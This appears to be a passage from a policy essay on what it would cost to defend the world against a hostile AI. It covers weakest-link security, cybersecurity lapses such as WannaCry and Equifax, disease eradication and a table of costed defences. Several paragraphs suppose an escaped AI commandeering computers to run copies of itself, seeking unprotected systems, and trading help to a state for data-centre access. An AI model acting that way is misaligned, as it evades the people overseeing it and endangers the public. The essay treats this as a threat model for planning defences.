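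Suppose ten countries share an island that is only as well protected as its lowest wall, and each meter of wall height costs a country $1 billion. Nine have five-meter walls, and the tenth can afford only two meters. If the nine each add a meter, they spend $9 billion and gain nothing. If they instead spend $3 billion to raise the tenth country's wall by three meters, the whole island has five-meter protection. Rich defenders therefore often do best by paying to improve poorer countries' defenses.

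Hirshleifer found that free riding is less of a problem with seawalls than with most shared goods, because anyone who builds a lower wall also reduces their own protection. But this depends on people trusting one another to do their share. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, each player chose how much effort to make, and everyone's reward depended on the lowest choice in the group. Most pairs settled on the highest effort, but groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the lowest because each player expected at least one other to choose low effort.

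Partial coverage can be enough to stop outbreaks of most diseases. Suppose protective equipment cuts people's risk of catching a disease to one eighteenth of what it would otherwise be, and everyone mixes at random. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, outbreaks die out once 71% of people use the equipment. If each would infect 18, everyone has to use it. Partial coverage is much less useful against an AI that needs somewhere to run copies of itself. If attackers could take over only 1% of a billion computers, they would still have ten million.

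Murphy and Stone show that many organizations are far from full coverage. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% required a second proof of identity at login. In 2017, the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old update. It caused more than $4 billion in damage, although the attackers collected only about $250,000. Attackers can therefore do great harm by using weaknesses that careful organizations have already fixed.

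An organization can fix nearly everything and still be breached. The credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious software flaw in March 2017 and repaired most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended that the company make a complete list of its systems, but nobody had finished it.

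Murphy and Stone warn that organizations like these often improve only after an attack. If AI causes many attacks at once, the organizations will all compete for the same few security experts, and replacing old systems can still take years.

Disease eradication is the closest real example of paying for the last few percent of protection. The campaign that ended smallpox in the 1970s cost about $300 million, and international donors paid roughly a third. Polio has been much harder to eradicate. Since 1988, vaccination has cut cases by more than 99%, at a cost of roughly $20 billion, but the virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where conflict and distrust keep vaccinators from reaching some children. An AI attacker, unlike a virus, would also look for unprotected places.

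Some governments may not cooperate at any price. A state might refuse inspections, shelter criminals, or let an escaped AI use its data centers in exchange for the AI's help. Other countries could cut the state's network connections or stop selling it chips, but they would lose trade and might push it to work more closely with the attacker. There is no credible estimate of what universal participation would cost.

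### Adding up the costs

The table spreads each cost over ten years to give a rough total. The figures for the Linux kernel, transformers and grain are illustrative calculations, and the respirator figure applies Snyder-Beattie's price to the world's population.

| Measure | Price and period | Average per year over ten years | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting 100 million lines in Rust (Bradley and Sastry) | $100 million over 5 years | $0.01 billion | Up to 70% of vulnerabilities in that code |
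| Verifying a kernel the size of Linux by seL4's original method | $14 billion, no schedule | $1.4 billion | Attacks that require the kernel to break its specification |
| Apollo Program for Biodefense, United States | $100 billion over 10 years | $10 billion | No estimate |
| Pandemic preparation, worldwide | $31 billion a year | $31 billion | No estimate for designed diseases |
| Respirators for everyone | $82 billion every 20 years | $8.2 billion | Most airborne infection while people wear them |
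| Vaccines within 100 days | $3.5 billion over 5 years | $0.4 billion | Only diseases for which a vaccine works |
| 200 spare transformers, United States | $2 billion, several years to build | $0.2 billion | No attacks, but shorter blackouts |
| A year's grain for everyone | $450 billion plus storage, a decade or more | $45 billion | No attacks, but less starvation |

The whole list would cost about $96 billion a year. That is less than 0.1% of world output, which was about $110 trillion in 2024, and under 4% of world military spending, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at about $2.7 trillion that year. Even ten times as much would be less than 1% of world output.

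The total leaves out what may be the largest costs. No good estimate exists for rewriting the private code in factories, vehicles and medical devices, or for replacing the machines that can't run the new code. The table also excludes the staff who would install and maintain these defenses in millions of organizations, and any protection against deception. Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025, more than twice the annual total in the table. Despite that spending, most British businesses in the survey lacked basic protections, so a larger budget would do little unless it reached the organizations that now spend least.

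None of these plans includes an estimate of whether it would lower an attacker's chance of success below the attack threshold on every route, even for today's attackers, so we can't work out how much deterrence the money would buy.

Time is also scarcer than money. The Rust project would take five years and the biodefense program ten, while the polio campaign has lasted nearly four decades. If a hostile AI appears within a few years, defenders can count only on the respirators they have stockpiled and the code they have rewritten by then, even if the full programs are funded.
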